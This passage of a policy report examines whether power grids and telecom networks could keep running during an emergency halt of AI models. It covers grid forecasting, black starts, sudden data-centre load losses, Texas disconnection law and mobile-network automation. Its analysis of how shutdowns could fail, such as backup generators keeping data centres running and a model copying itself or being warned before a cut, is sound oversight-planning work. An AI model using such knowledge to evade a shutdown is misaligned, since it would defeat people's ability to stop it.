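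Average forecast errors can hide much larger errors during extreme weather. Kroposki compares the 69 GW that Texas demand reached in February 2021 with planning figures of 57 GW for a typical winter peak and 67 GW for an extreme one. The planning figures are not day-ahead forecasts, but the 12 GW gap between the typical peak and actual demand is far larger than the difference between a 2 percent and a 3 percent error. Machine learning may not help much on such days, because a model trained on past winters has few similar ones to learn from.

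Grids must also have the extra reserves available. According to Utility Dive, NERC's 2026 assessment found that breakdowns made conventional power stations unavailable 9.2 percent of the time in 2025, and that deployable reserves are shrinking as a result. The American Public Power Association gives the historical norm as 7 to 8 percent. For 60 GW of conventional plant, the increase is equivalent to losing 0.7 to 1.3 GW. Grids have therefore recently absorbed a loss comparable to the one in the example, but now have less room to absorb another.

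An operator that runs out of reserves can buy power from neighbours or pay large consumers to use less. As a last resort, it cuts off some customers in turn to protect the rest. According to NERC, North American operators cut off customers this way for 70.5 hours in 2021, all during the February cold, and for less than half an hour in 2024. An AI shutdown in mild weather would probably not cause more of these cuts, but one during a week like the one Texas had that February might.

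### Running with fewer computers

Nobody has tested a grid by shutting down its machine learning, but grid operators fairly often lose the use of conventional computer systems. The most important of these are SCADA, which collects measurements from substations and lets operators switch equipment remotely, and the energy management system, which uses those measurements to calculate the state of the grid and run automatic generation control.

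NERC counted 42 significant failures of energy management systems in 2024, 27 of which involved a complete loss of monitoring or control. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or supply to customers. Software was the most common cause from 2020 to 2024, but some failures had mundane causes. One control centre lost its view of the grid after somebody misconfigured the replacement for a failed clock. Others lost contact with a second centre that housed their computers, in some cases because a software licence had expired. Such failures continue, and NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new guidance on a SCADA failover and a loss of telecommunications.

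These figures show that a grid can run for a while without central computers. Governors keep working, power stations follow their last instructions, and staff telephone each other. But the average failure from 2020 to 2024 lasted only 77 minutes, and the systems were available 99.992 percent of the time, so the record provides little evidence about a loss that lasts for days.

Restoring power after a blackout is harder if the computers fail too. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC studied how eight utilities would do it without SCADA or their energy management systems (FERC, 2017). All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly and with more people. Control-room staff would learn the grid's frequency by calling power stations, whose own equipment measures and controls it. Field crews would read voltages at substations, report them by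 voice, and operate switches on instruction.

The utilities had different ways of finding enough people. One planned to staff certain substations around the clock and send crews from them on fixed routes to inspect others. Some would also send workers who normally maintain or build lines. One utility was adding refresher training for such workers after an exercise. All eight believed they had enough staff.

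That belief is the weakest part of the evidence. FERC chose volunteers that it considered competent, looking for utilities with experience of blackouts or severe storms. It relied on their documents and on interviews, and did not test the belief by switching off any utility's SCADA. The utilities also expected trouble with communications, because mobile networks might be overloaded and satellite phones have limited capacity and a delay that makes conversation harder. Most of them used mass-alert systems owned by outside vendors. If a vendor hosts its system in a data centre that the authorities have closed, a utility could lose its quickest way of calling in the extra staff.

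In the attack that prompted FERC's study, on 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment needed to close the breakers remotely, so staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies then worked for months with limited remote control.

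Ukraine therefore provides evidence of endurance that NERC's figures cannot, but only for switching. The three companies delivered electricity locally while the national operator, whose computers still worked, kept balancing generation and demand. The companies' crews were also used to operating substations by hand, which might not be true at a more automated utility.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what can happen when operators do not know that a computer has failed. Shortly after 2 pm, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working without warning. Over the next hour and a half, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and the operators, who saw no alarms, took no effective action. Shortly after 4 pm the failures spread across the region, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Most had it back within two days.

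Losing a forecast is less dangerous when operators know about it. If the authorities announce that a forecasting service will stop at noon, staff can raise reserves and switch to another method. The risk is greater if a supplier's model stops and the screen keeps showing its last forecast. A simple alarm that checks the age of each forecast would prevent this without using AI.

### Restarting a dead grid

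If a halt coincided with a blackout, operators would have to perform a black start, as they did in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any, so after a total blackout operators must begin with stations that can start without outside power, such as a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with a diesel generator.

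Operators begin by opening breakers, so that the first generator does not have to supply a whole city. They then connect that generator through a planned route, called a cranking path, to a larger station that cannot start without outside power. As more generation comes on, they reconnect customers in small blocks, because a large block would lower the frequency and could shut the generators down again. A common rule of thumb limits each block to about 5 percent of the generating capacity already running. With 200 megawatts running, the next block would be at most about 10 megawatts, so the early stages are slow.

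This creates several islands of working grid. In each one, a single generator usually holds the frequency steady while the others follow. To join two islands, staff match their voltage, frequency and timing before closing the breaker between them. If the blackout was caused by a cyberattack that might still be under way, some of FERC's utilities would keep the islands apart for longer, so that a second failure would black out a smaller area.

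None of these steps requires a trained model. The utilities told FERC that they can start the first generators, control frequency and join islands without even SCADA. A black start requires fuel, working telephones or radios, crews who can reach the substations, and batteries to operate the breakers there. FERC recommended backup power that lasts longer than the usual batteries, because restoration would take more time without SCADA. The software that estimates the state of the grid also does not work without SCADA, so the utilities must calculate in advance whether each step of the restoration route will keep voltages within limits.

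Practice is harder to guarantee than equipment. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some critical tasks are so rare that operators may never perform them in a whole career, yet must still be able to. Black start is one example. ERCOT's general list of possible AI uses in the power industry includes restoration after blackouts, and an AI adviser could help an inexperienced crew considerably. But if the crew trained only with the adviser, black start, the one procedure that now works without computers, would start to depend on them.

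### From lost computers to lost AI

Losing SCADA is in one way much worse than losing machine learning, because operators can no longer see the grid or switch equipment remotely. They could still do both if trained models were halted. A utility that can restart its network by telephone should be able to run an intact one with a cruder forecast. This argument seems strong enough for a shutdown order that covers only frontier models, since the operators described here do not use such models to control the grid.

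The argument weakens as a halt grows longer. When SCADA fails at noon, the operator still has the generation schedule made the day before, which is probably good enough for an hour or two. A halt also leaves today's schedule in place, but it makes tomorrow's less reliable because it disrupts the forecasts behind it. The effects would build up over days as operators started too few power stations, or started too many and used up fuel and exhausted staff. Neither NERC's 77-minute average nor the six hours in Ukraine is evidence of how well grids would cope with that.

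Most computer failures also affect one control centre at a time, so neighbouring grids can lend power and keep the frequency stable. A national halt would make every operator's forecasts worse on the same day. If all the operators raised their reserves at once, fewer would have any to lend. In the illustrative example, ten such grids would together seek 17 GW of extra reserve. Their forecast errors would partly cancel out if they shared reserves, but less so in a heatwave that covered all of them.

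The evidence about lost computers applies more directly to an order that closes whole data centres, because some utilities would lose conventional software too. The NERC security rules are reassuring for North American control rooms but do not cover everything a grid needs. A weather service, a fuel supplier or a vendor's alert system may rely on a data centre that the control room does not use. Closing the data centres would also remove their demand for electricity within moments, which is a separate problem for the grid's fast controls.

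### More solar, wind and batteries

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that normally add no inertia. If inverters replaced half of the spinning machines in the invented grid, the stored energy would fall to 120 gigawatt-seconds. Losing the same power station would then make the frequency drop at 0.30 hertz a second instead of 0.15, giving governors half as long to react.

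Batteries can make up for this because they respond faster than a turbine. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that they have improved frequency control on the Texas and western grids. The usual inverter controls adjust output according to a fixed curve, so they would keep working during an AI shutdown. A grid with many batteries therefore relies more on software in the first seconds after a failure, but that software doesn't have to use machine learning.

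Planning is different because it relies on forecasts of wind and solar output, which depends on the weather and is usually harder to forecast accurately than demand. Suppose that wind and solar plants supply 30 of the invented grid's 60 GW, and that losing machine learning raises the average error in forecasting their output from 10 to 15 percent. That adds 1.5 GW of error, compared with 0.6 GW from the demand forecast. These figures are also invented, but ERCOT already considers traditional forecasting methods often inadequate for a grid with so much wind and solar power.

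Batteries add a further difficulty because they run out. An operator can measure how much charge they hold at noon, but needs a forecast to know how much they will hold at the evening peak. Without a forecast, the operator could ask owners to keep their batteries full until evening. This is safe, but the batteries could not earn money or help the grid in the meantime. Home batteries are harder to manage if a company controls thousands of them through a data centre, because closing the data centre could leave them charging or discharging on old instructions.

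The grid's dependence on machine learning will therefore probably grow even if no utility uses an AI agent in its control room. How much that matters in a halt depends on whether operators keep their older forecasting methods. If an operator drops its simple forecast because the machine-learned one is better in every ordinary week, it will have no second forecast to check against and no replacement ready when the machine-learned one is shut down.

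## What cutting off data centres does to the grid

Cutting the grid supply to an AI data centre does not require the owner's cooperation, but it could disturb everyone else's electricity while the AI kept running. Most large data centres can run for a day or more without the grid, and the grid has to absorb the loss of a very large customer within seconds.

### Why the computers keep running

When grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over instantly. NERC's *Incident Review*, an investigation of a disturbance in 2024, describes the main designs. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), each with a bank of batteries, while others put a unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in every rack of computers. A few use a heavy flywheel that generates power while a diesel engine starts. These systems only need to supply power until the site's own generators are running.

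| Supply | Typical duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | Several seconds | The wheel slows down |
| Batteries | 5 to 15 minutes at full load | The charge runs out |
| Diesel generators | One to three days on stored fuel | The tanks run dry, an engine fails, or staff switch it off |
| On-site gas power plant | As long as gas arrives | Somebody closes the gas supply |

These are rough industry figures, and individual sites vary widely. Many owners have contracts for emergency fuel deliveries, so authorities who cut the grid supply would also have to stop the tankers and then wait days for the fuel on site to run out. This is why Scher and Thiergart want the operator to disconnect both the main and the backup supplies. Staff on site can do that quickly, while a utility can disconnect only its own line.

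Some data centres may not use the grid at all, so a grid operator could not cut their power. In Texas, sites that generate their own power and have no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process for connecting large customers, according to the American Public Power Association, although the state may still require them to register.

Rules that protect the grid may also encourage data centres to install more backup power. In 2026 Texas regulators allowed a data centre to share a site with a power plant on condition that it cut its demand when the grid was short of power. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Utility Dive, Chris Talley of GridTracker wrote that this kind of project "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later explained that he meant enough to run without the grid for a meaningful time, and called this an untested assumption. If he is right, such rules also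 make data centres harder to shut down from outside.

### What happened in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and many of them left the grid together on the evening of 10 July 2024, after a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches tried three times from each end to put the line back into service, and nearby data centres experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

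About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. According to NERC, many data centres have controls that count voltage dips and typically switch the site to backup power after three dips in a minute. The site then stays on backup until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW of the demand disappeared at the third dip and did not return for hours.

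A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, the grid operator for the region. The largest loss so far came at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from another 230-kilovolt line because of an overheated connection. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Data centres drawing about 2,970 MW switched to backup power within half a minute. This raised the grid voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two losses. Dominion's area lost about 22 percent of its demand.

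The grid coped, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. The data centres reconnected within half an hour. Tim McLaughlin of Reuters reported flickering lights in northern Virginia and voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

These events suggest that the grid can withstand a sudden loss of data-centre demand, but that cutting the power supply may not stop AI. Thousands of megawatts of computing left the grid, and backup systems presumably kept most of it running, as designed. A real halt could also be larger. According to Dominion's figures, data centres account for 27 percent of its record peak of 25,192 MW, or roughly 6,800 MW. Closing them all at once would remove almost twice as much demand as the July 2026 event, and that demand would not return in half an hour.

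Regulators have responded mainly to the accidental losses. In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies recommendations, and their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and crypto mines. In May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "essential actions", including collecting data on how fast each site can lower and raise its demand. Companies had to report on their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the actions. The matter is urgent because, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), these losses happen in seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

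The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through brief faults until 2027. Such rules should prevent accidents like those in Virginia, but they would not reduce the effect of a deliberate shutdown on the grid. The data on each site's size and speed would help more with that, because officials could use it to plan the order in which to close the sites.

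### Frequency and voltage

When demand vanishes, power stations briefly produce more electricity than customers use. The surplus speeds up the spinning generators, and the frequency rises. This is the reverse of losing a power station, and the same equation applies. Engineers often write it using the *inertia constant*, which is a generator's stored kinetic energy divided by its rated capacity:

initial rate of change = (power lost × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

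ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) puts the inertia constant at about 3.8 to 5.1 seconds for nuclear plants and 2.4 to 5.2 seconds for coal plants. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has running generators with a total capacity of 50 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, a unit close to gigawatts) and an average constant of 4 seconds. If it suddenly loses 3 GW of data centres, the frequency starts to rise at (3 × 60) / (2 × 4 × 50), or 0.45 hertz a second. Without any corrective response, it would reach 60.4 hertz in about 0.9 seconds. When ERCOT (2012) studied how much demand Texas could safely disconnect at once, it treated an overshoot to 60.4 hertz as the limit.

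Governors respond first, this time by reducing output. With the common setting described earlier, they cut it by 2 percent of a generator's capacity for every 0.06 hertz the frequency rises. Generation has to fall by 3 GW, or 6 percent, so the frequency would settle at about 60.18 hertz if every generator responded. If only a third could respond, it would settle at about 60.54 hertz, above the 60.4 mark. Power Magazine points out that generators already at their minimum output cannot go any lower.

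If the frequency keeps rising, relays disconnect generators to protect them from damage. Losing a few generators corrects the surplus. If too many disconnect together, the surplus becomes a shortage, the frequency falls, and other relays begin cutting off customers. In the worst case, the region loses all power and needs a black start. Hospitals and telephone networks would then be on backup power, while the data centres would still be running on theirs.

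How likely this is depends heavily on the size of the grid. The July 2026 loss raised the frequency of the huge eastern grid to only 60.092 hertz. Texas has a much smaller grid of its own. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes faults near Odessa in December 2022 that removed about 1,600 MW of demand, mostly from customers other than data centres. The frequency reached 60.235 hertz and took 12.5 minutes to return to normal. For each megawatt lost, the frequency rose about six times as much as in Virginia.

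ERCOT has therefore set a limit on how much demand Texas can lose at once without endangering frequency stability. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) gives this limit as 3,200 MW, up from 2,600 MW in 2025. Four groups of large customers could exceed this limit in a single fault if they used all the power that ERCOT has approved for them, though each group now uses less.

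The limit depends on the hour. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), its original analysis used the situation at 2:47 am on 12 March 2024, when generators had unusually little room to reduce their output. A windy night may have less inertia, but operators can turn wind farms down, so it isn't necessarily the worst time for a halt.

Voltage is a more local problem. Utilities install capacitors to hold voltage up where demand is heavy. When the demand disappears, the capacitors push the voltage too high until relays or operators switch them off. In 2024 the voltage peaked 7 percent above normal, which did no harm. In 2026 high voltage set off the second wave of disconnections. This was a small cascade, which Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish from failures with a shared cause.

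The power that data centres stop using can also surge into neighbouring grids. In July 2026 PJM's exports to its neighbours jumped from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in half a minute. Such surges can overload the lines leaving an area, and ERCOT has lowered the flow limits on some of its own lines as a precaution, according to ESIG, an association of grid engineers. In a national halt, the neighbours would also be losing data centres and could not absorb the surplus as easily.

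### Cutting in stages

A staged halt avoids most of the disturbance to the grid by giving power stations time to reduce their output between steps. Stages are needed even if a company stops its models through software, without touching the electrical equipment. If it stops every model with one command, its chips fall idle and their demand for power drops within seconds, much as if somebody had opened a breaker.

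No rule seems to set how fast officials could close a region's data centres, but ERCOT's figures allow a rough estimate. For a study of 2030 and 2031, ERCOT (2025) assumed 15.2 GW of large electronic loads, which include data centres and crypto mines. If operators disconnected 1,600 MW at a time, half the present limit, and waited 15 minutes between steps, they would need ten steps over two and a quarter hours. The 15-minute wait is slightly longer than the grid took to recover in 2022. The steps could be larger on the eastern grid, but operators would have to watch local voltage.

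A couple of hours is acceptable for a model that is merely unsafe to use, but may be far too long for one that is copying itself to other computers. Officials could reduce the conflict by first closing the sites that run the suspect model, provided they know which sites those are and closing them together would stay under the limit. They could also telephone the grid operator ten minutes beforehand so that it could lower generation and switch off capacitors. An unannounced cut makes sense only if the warning might reach the AI.

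Once the grid has settled, losing the data centres helps it. The hypothetical grid that lost its machine-learned forecasts needed 1.7 GW of extra reserves, and closing 3 GW of data centres would free more than enough capacity to provide them. Reconnection also needs care, because NERC considers how fast large customers return as important as how fast generators change their output.

### Texas's power to disconnect large customers

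The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, is the clearest American law on disconnecting data centres. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law is meant to keep large customers from endangering the grid's reliability, and that it could prevent a repeat of the February 2021 winter storm outages, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. The law's powers to cut demand are designed for electricity shortages, which limits their use in an AI emergency.

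SB 6 contains three separate arrangements:

- **Backup or curtailment.** New or expanded sites above 75 MW must disclose backup generators that can meet at least half their demand. In a shortage, ERCOT can have the utility require such a site either to run its generators or to reduce its use. ERCOT must first use up nearly all the reserves it can buy.
- **Forced disconnection.** Customers connected to high-voltage lines after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when it is already cutting off other customers. Certain critical industrial and natural gas sites are exempt.
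- **Paid reductions.** ERCOT must create a service that pays sites of at least 75 MW to reduce their use in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

A data centre can obey the first kind of order by starting its generators and keep all its chips running. Forced disconnection comes closer to shutting the site down, but the generators would start then too. The paid service is much too slow for an emergency halt. The 75 MW threshold leaves out sites that could hold tens of thousands of AI chips, and neither compulsory arrangement covers most of the data centres Texas already had.

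ERCOT would also need separate legal authority to disconnect a site because of dangerous AI, since the SB 6 power applies to electricity shortages. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not provide that authority, because its orders go to AI companies rather than utilities. Still, SB 6 makes utilities install and maintain the disconnection equipment, which is probably the slowest part of setting up an emergency AI cutoff. A later law could authorise using that equipment in an AI emergency and require the site to shut down its generators as well.

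### Whether the signal depends on AI

Under SB 6, ERCOT instructs the utility, which then instructs or disconnects the customer. Neither step needs a trained model. Under ERCOT's operating guide (ERCOT, 2022), staff announce early warnings to transmission companies by voice over hotlines and post them online. The utility can then open a breaker through SCADA or send a crew to the substation. ERCOT may use machine learning to forecast shortages, but officials ordering an AI halt would not be waiting for a shortage.

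The last link, from grid operator to data centre, is less certain. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asks grid operators to be able to send data centres instructions by voice, SCADA or "other communication platforms". A platform that a vendor hosts in a data centre could fail during the halt, and nobody may answer the telephone at a site that its owner monitors remotely with AI. Opening the breaker avoids both problems but leaves the site's generators running, and shutting those down requires reaching somebody inside.

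A utility could follow one practice order from ERCOT's control room to the breaker and list every program and telephone link the order relies on. No Texas utility seems to have published such a list.

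## Telecommunications networks when their AI is removed

Equipment that contains no trained model can carry a telephone call all the way from a grid operator to a data centre. Telecommunications companies use AI mainly to manage their networks, for example to tune radio settings, save electricity and find faults. Without AI, calls and data should keep flowing at first, but problems would build up as conditions change and equipment breaks. A power cut disables a network much faster, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 showed.

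### Carrying traffic and managing the network

A router forwards each packet of data by looking up its destination in a table. Routers build these tables by exchanging messages under fixed routing protocols, and if a link fails they work out another route, usually within seconds or minutes. This is conventional automation. In most networks, mobile base stations also use conventional automation for their basic work of assigning radio channels to phones and handing each phone over to the next cell as its user moves.

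Trained models are more common in the software that adjusts the base stations. Some newer mobile networks follow specifications from the O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers that wants radio equipment from different makers to work together. These specifications add two controllers outside the base station. The faster one responds within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, according to ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024), which republishes one of the specifications. The slower one trains models and supplies them to the faster one, according to the O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source versions of this software. ETSI's *Non-RT RIC & A1/R1 interface* (2025) describes an application for the slower controller that learns from days to months of performance data, predicts demand at different times and places, and allocates capacity to match.

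| Function | Use of trained models | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Packet forwarding and routing | None | None |
| Self-organising radio functions, such as updating lists of neighbouring cells | Sometimes, though many follow fixed rules | Some settings stop adapting |
| Radio controllers and their applications | Often | Base stations return to their own methods |
| Fault correlation, which groups alarms that share a cause | Often, alongside fixed rules | Staff see many more separate alarms |
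| AI agents that diagnose faults and propose repairs | Always, usually a language model | Staff diagnose faults themselves |

An order limited to frontier models would probably affect only the agents, because the other functions use small models that an operator can run on its own servers.

### Levels of autonomy

The industry measures automation on a scale that the TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, set out in *Autonomous Networks* (2019).

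| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People do everything |
| 1 | Assisted | Software carries out some repetitive tasks |
| 2 | Partial | Software makes changes and helps monitor the network, but people decide |
| 3 | Conditional | Software makes some decisions within limits that people set |
| 4 | High | Software monitors, analyses, decides and acts, while people still help set the goals |
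| 5 | Full | Software also sets the goals |

Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* stresses that a Level 4 network still has an operations team. That is reassuring if the AI has to be shut down, although a team that mostly sets goals may be out of practice at repairs.

TM Forum's scale of network autonomy does not distinguish trained models from fixed rules, so a network's level is a poor guide to what it would lose without AI. *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (TM Forum, 2023) also allows an operator to assess only part of its network, so "Level 4" may describe only the handling of broadband faults. Trained models are probably common at Level 4, since TM Forum's definition of that level includes making predictions from real-time data.

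Operators' own claims are mostly about plans. In *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, Serberis (2024) counted fourteen operators that had announced plans to reach Level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. In *Navigating autonomous networks*, IBM reports that 6 percent of operators already run highly autonomous networks and expects 22 percent to reach Level 4 within three years. IBM sells automation to these companies, and its figures presumably rest on operators' self-reports. If the figures are roughly right, most operators in 2026 still have staff who do much of this work.

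### The first hours of a halt

If an order stops every trained model in a mobile network but leaves the conventional software running, base stations keep their last settings, phones stay connected and routers continue forwarding packets.

The O-RAN specifications include a safeguard for this stage. ETSI requires a base station to work independently if the fast controller or the link to it fails, although users may lose some extra services that only the controller can provide. In networks without O-RAN controllers, any such safeguard depends on the supplier's design.

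A halt could bypass this protection by stopping an application's model while leaving the controller running. An application can have a base station suspend a procedure and wait for instructions. If none arrive before a timer runs out, the base station either continues the procedure or abandons it, depending on whether engineers set it to "continue" or "halt". If the application approves handovers between cells, the "continue" setting makes every handover slightly late. With "halt", the handovers fail and people in moving cars may lose their calls, even though the controller and the link are working. Engineers can prevent this if, before stopping the model, they cancel the standing request that makes the base station wait.

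Energy-saving software creates a different problem because at night it switches off cells that add capacity and leaves on the ones that provide basic coverage. If a site has five equal cells and the software puts four to sleep at 2 am, a halt at 3 am would leave the site with a fifth of its capacity in the morning unless something wakes them. People could probably still make calls, but data would be slow, and a public emergency would make the congestion worse. The O-RAN requirement keeps a working base station working, but it may not wake a sleeping cell. A timer that switches on every cell at 6 am or a technician with a list of the sleeping cells would solve the problem without AI.

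The network's tuning worsens more slowly, as new buildings block signals and holiday crowds move to the coast while the antennas stay set for last month's traffic. Engineers can correct the worst areas by hand, as they did before these tools existed. Operators may find it harder to take back work they automated because people were too slow. A 2018 TM Forum survey on why the industry was automating listed, as one possible answer, new technology that has to run faster than manual processes can.

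### When faults pile up

Fault handling is probably the most serious loss in a long halt. No operator seems to have published its daily number of alarms together with the share its AI filters out and the number of staff this saves, so the figures in this example are invented.

A network has 2,000 faults a day, which set off 100,000 alarms because one broken cable can trigger alarms at dozens of sites. A trained model groups the alarms by cause. Staff then spend six minutes on each fault, or 200 hours in all, which takes 25 people working eight-hour shifts.

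Without the model, staff also have to read the alarms. Reading them at 30 seconds each adds 833 hours of work, so the operator needs about 129 people a day. If the operator has kept fixed rules that hide 90 percent of the alarms, such as those from every site beyond a broken cable, reading the rest takes only 83 hours, and about 35 people a day are enough.

If the operator has the rules but cannot find extra staff, its 25 people clear about 1,400 faults a day and have a backlog of about 4,000 after a week. Without the rules, they clear fewer than 400 a day and the backlog passes 11,000. Keeping the old rules therefore matters more than hiring ten extra people, and it costs little as long as somebody updates them when the network changes.

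Staff would deal with the worst faults first, so a backlog of 4,000 faults does not mean 4,000 places without a signal. Many faults do no harm at first because traffic moves to a spare link. But that part of the network then has no spare, so the next fault there cuts people off. Repairs would slow down, since technicians would have to work out for themselves what an AI agent used to tell them before they set off.

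An order that closes whole data centres could disable a network much sooner. The core of a mobile network checks each phone's identity and sets up its calls, and some operators run parts of it on rented cloud computers. If those computers stop, phones may lose service within minutes even though every mast has power. Engineers may also lose access to the network, as they did at the Canadian operator Rogers in 2022.

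### The Iberian blackout

Telephone networks need electricity, and grid operators need working communication links to restore it after a blackout. The collapse of the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025 tested both dependences, although an AI halt played no part in it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the final report from the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors that made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect.

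Spain's mobile networks kept most users connected for a few hours after the Iberian grid collapsed. Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain’s Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, used signal data from users' phones to track the loss of service. Fewer than 0.5 percent of users had no signal before the blackout, but after two hours about 12 percent had none on the worst-hit network. The losses then slowed for a while, probably because many larger sites had batteries for four to six hours. Between 9 and 10 pm, more than half of users had no service across large parts of Spain. Kehoe estimated the battery times from the pattern of failures, which is hard to explain any other way.

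Operators differed widely in how much service they lost and for how long. Vodafone's customers were about half as likely as Orange's to lose service at the worst point, apparently because Vodafone had spread modest backup power across most of its sites. Movistar took almost a day and a half to recover fully, perhaps because many of its rural generators need somebody to visit them. In Portugal, up to 90 percent of customers of the newer operator DIGI had no coverage for over 24 hours, according to GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*. Mobile generators could help only a few places. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* mentions about two dozen for all of Portugal, which had more than 13,000 5G base stations.

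The centre of the internet was less disrupted than its edges. Traffic at four exchange points, where networks pass data to each other, fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, but the Internet Society's *When the lights went out* found that the main routers and data centres kept running. Kehoe, however, attributes slow internet in Morocco to Spanish routers and data centres going offline. Both may be right about different sites. Either way, data centres full of AI chips could have kept running while the people trying to reach them had no signal.

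Restoring the grid took longer than the batteries lasted. According to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes Iberian blackout*, the final report put restoration at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The Spanish figure presumably refers to the main transmission grid, because its operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had power back at all its substations by 4 am but did not restore 99.95 percent of demand until 7 am.

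Ortiz Noval's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* describes how e-distribución, a local distributor with 10.6 million customers without power, reconnected them. After the black start, Red Eléctrica told the company how much demand it could reconnect at each step, at first only 25 or 50 megawatts. One percent of customers had power at 2 pm and half had it by about 10 pm, when the mobile networks were at their worst. Some substations had lost their remote communications, so crews had to operate them on site. Almost 90 control-room technicians and about 750 field staff carried out some 25,500 operations. This is the company's own account, but it is good evidence that failed communications links slowed the recovery without stopping it.

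Grid operators commonly have private telephone networks with their own backup power, which would explain how those step-by-step instructions reached the distributors and the work continued while the public networks failed. ENTSO-E's press slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), list communication among the areas for recommendations on restoration. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the investigation, wants telecommunications guaranteed for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

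Spain plans to require much less backup power for mobile masts than for network control centres. *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) describes a decree that would, by its third year, require operators to maintain coverage for 75 percent of the population for four hours during a power cut. Control centres would need 24 hours of backup. In a repeat of the 2025 blackout, the centres would have power throughout, but many of the masts they control would run out of backup power in the late afternoon. The minister expected the decree to be approved before the end of 2026.

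American utilities plan to rely on crews when SCADA fails. Spain's experience suggests that if those crews carried only mobile phones, many would lose contact before the restoration was half done. Utilities therefore need their own radios, with batteries or generators that outlast the restoration.

### How soon a loss could block the halt

Most networks would work less well without their trained models but would keep running, at least for the first few days. Data would be slower where cells stayed in sleep mode, and users in some areas would have a poor signal, but officials could still telephone a data centre and ask whether the machines had stopped. After a week or more, unrepaired faults could start to cut off sites that the shutdown depends on. An operator can delay this for a long time if it keeps a list of the links used by the authorities, power companies and data centres, and repairs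 those first.

If a base station is configured to abandon a procedure when its controller application does not respond, the dependence could become blocking within seconds, but only for people who rely on that procedure. If the network's core runs in a building that the shutdown order closes, the dependence could become blocking within minutes and affect a whole country. Officials should find out where the core runs before deciding which buildings to close.

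If the halt also causes a blackout, for example because too many data centres disconnect at once, officials have roughly four to ten hours before much of the mobile network fails. Every site running on batteries would send alarms. Staff would know why without AI, but among those alarms they might miss one reporting that a generator had failed to start at the exchange carrying the crisis centre's calls.

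## Delivering and carrying out the order

Suppose a law like the AI Kill Switch Act is in force, and at 2 am on a Sunday the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to stop a frontier model. An official telephones the company's duty manager, who calls back on a number she already has to check the order is real. She logs in to the company's management software and tries to end the model's processes at three data centres. Two sites respond, but the third does not, so she sends an engineer, who drives for an hour, gets through the doors, cuts the power and calls her to confirm. The manager then reports to the official.

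Delivering and carrying out this order requires a telephone network, a login service, a management network, a door system and a working phone at the far end. Some of these may contain trained models. Many email services use them to filter out fraud, and an urgent message from an unfamiliar sender at 2 am can look like fraud. Some login services use them to flag suspicious attempts, and some door systems use them to recognise faces. If the order covers every trained model, carrying it out may leave the engineer unable to open the door.

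Even without AI, the systems on this route can disable each other. During large outages at Rogers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Facebook, skilled staff had trouble reaching or controlling their own companies' equipment.

### When the telephone company loses its telephones

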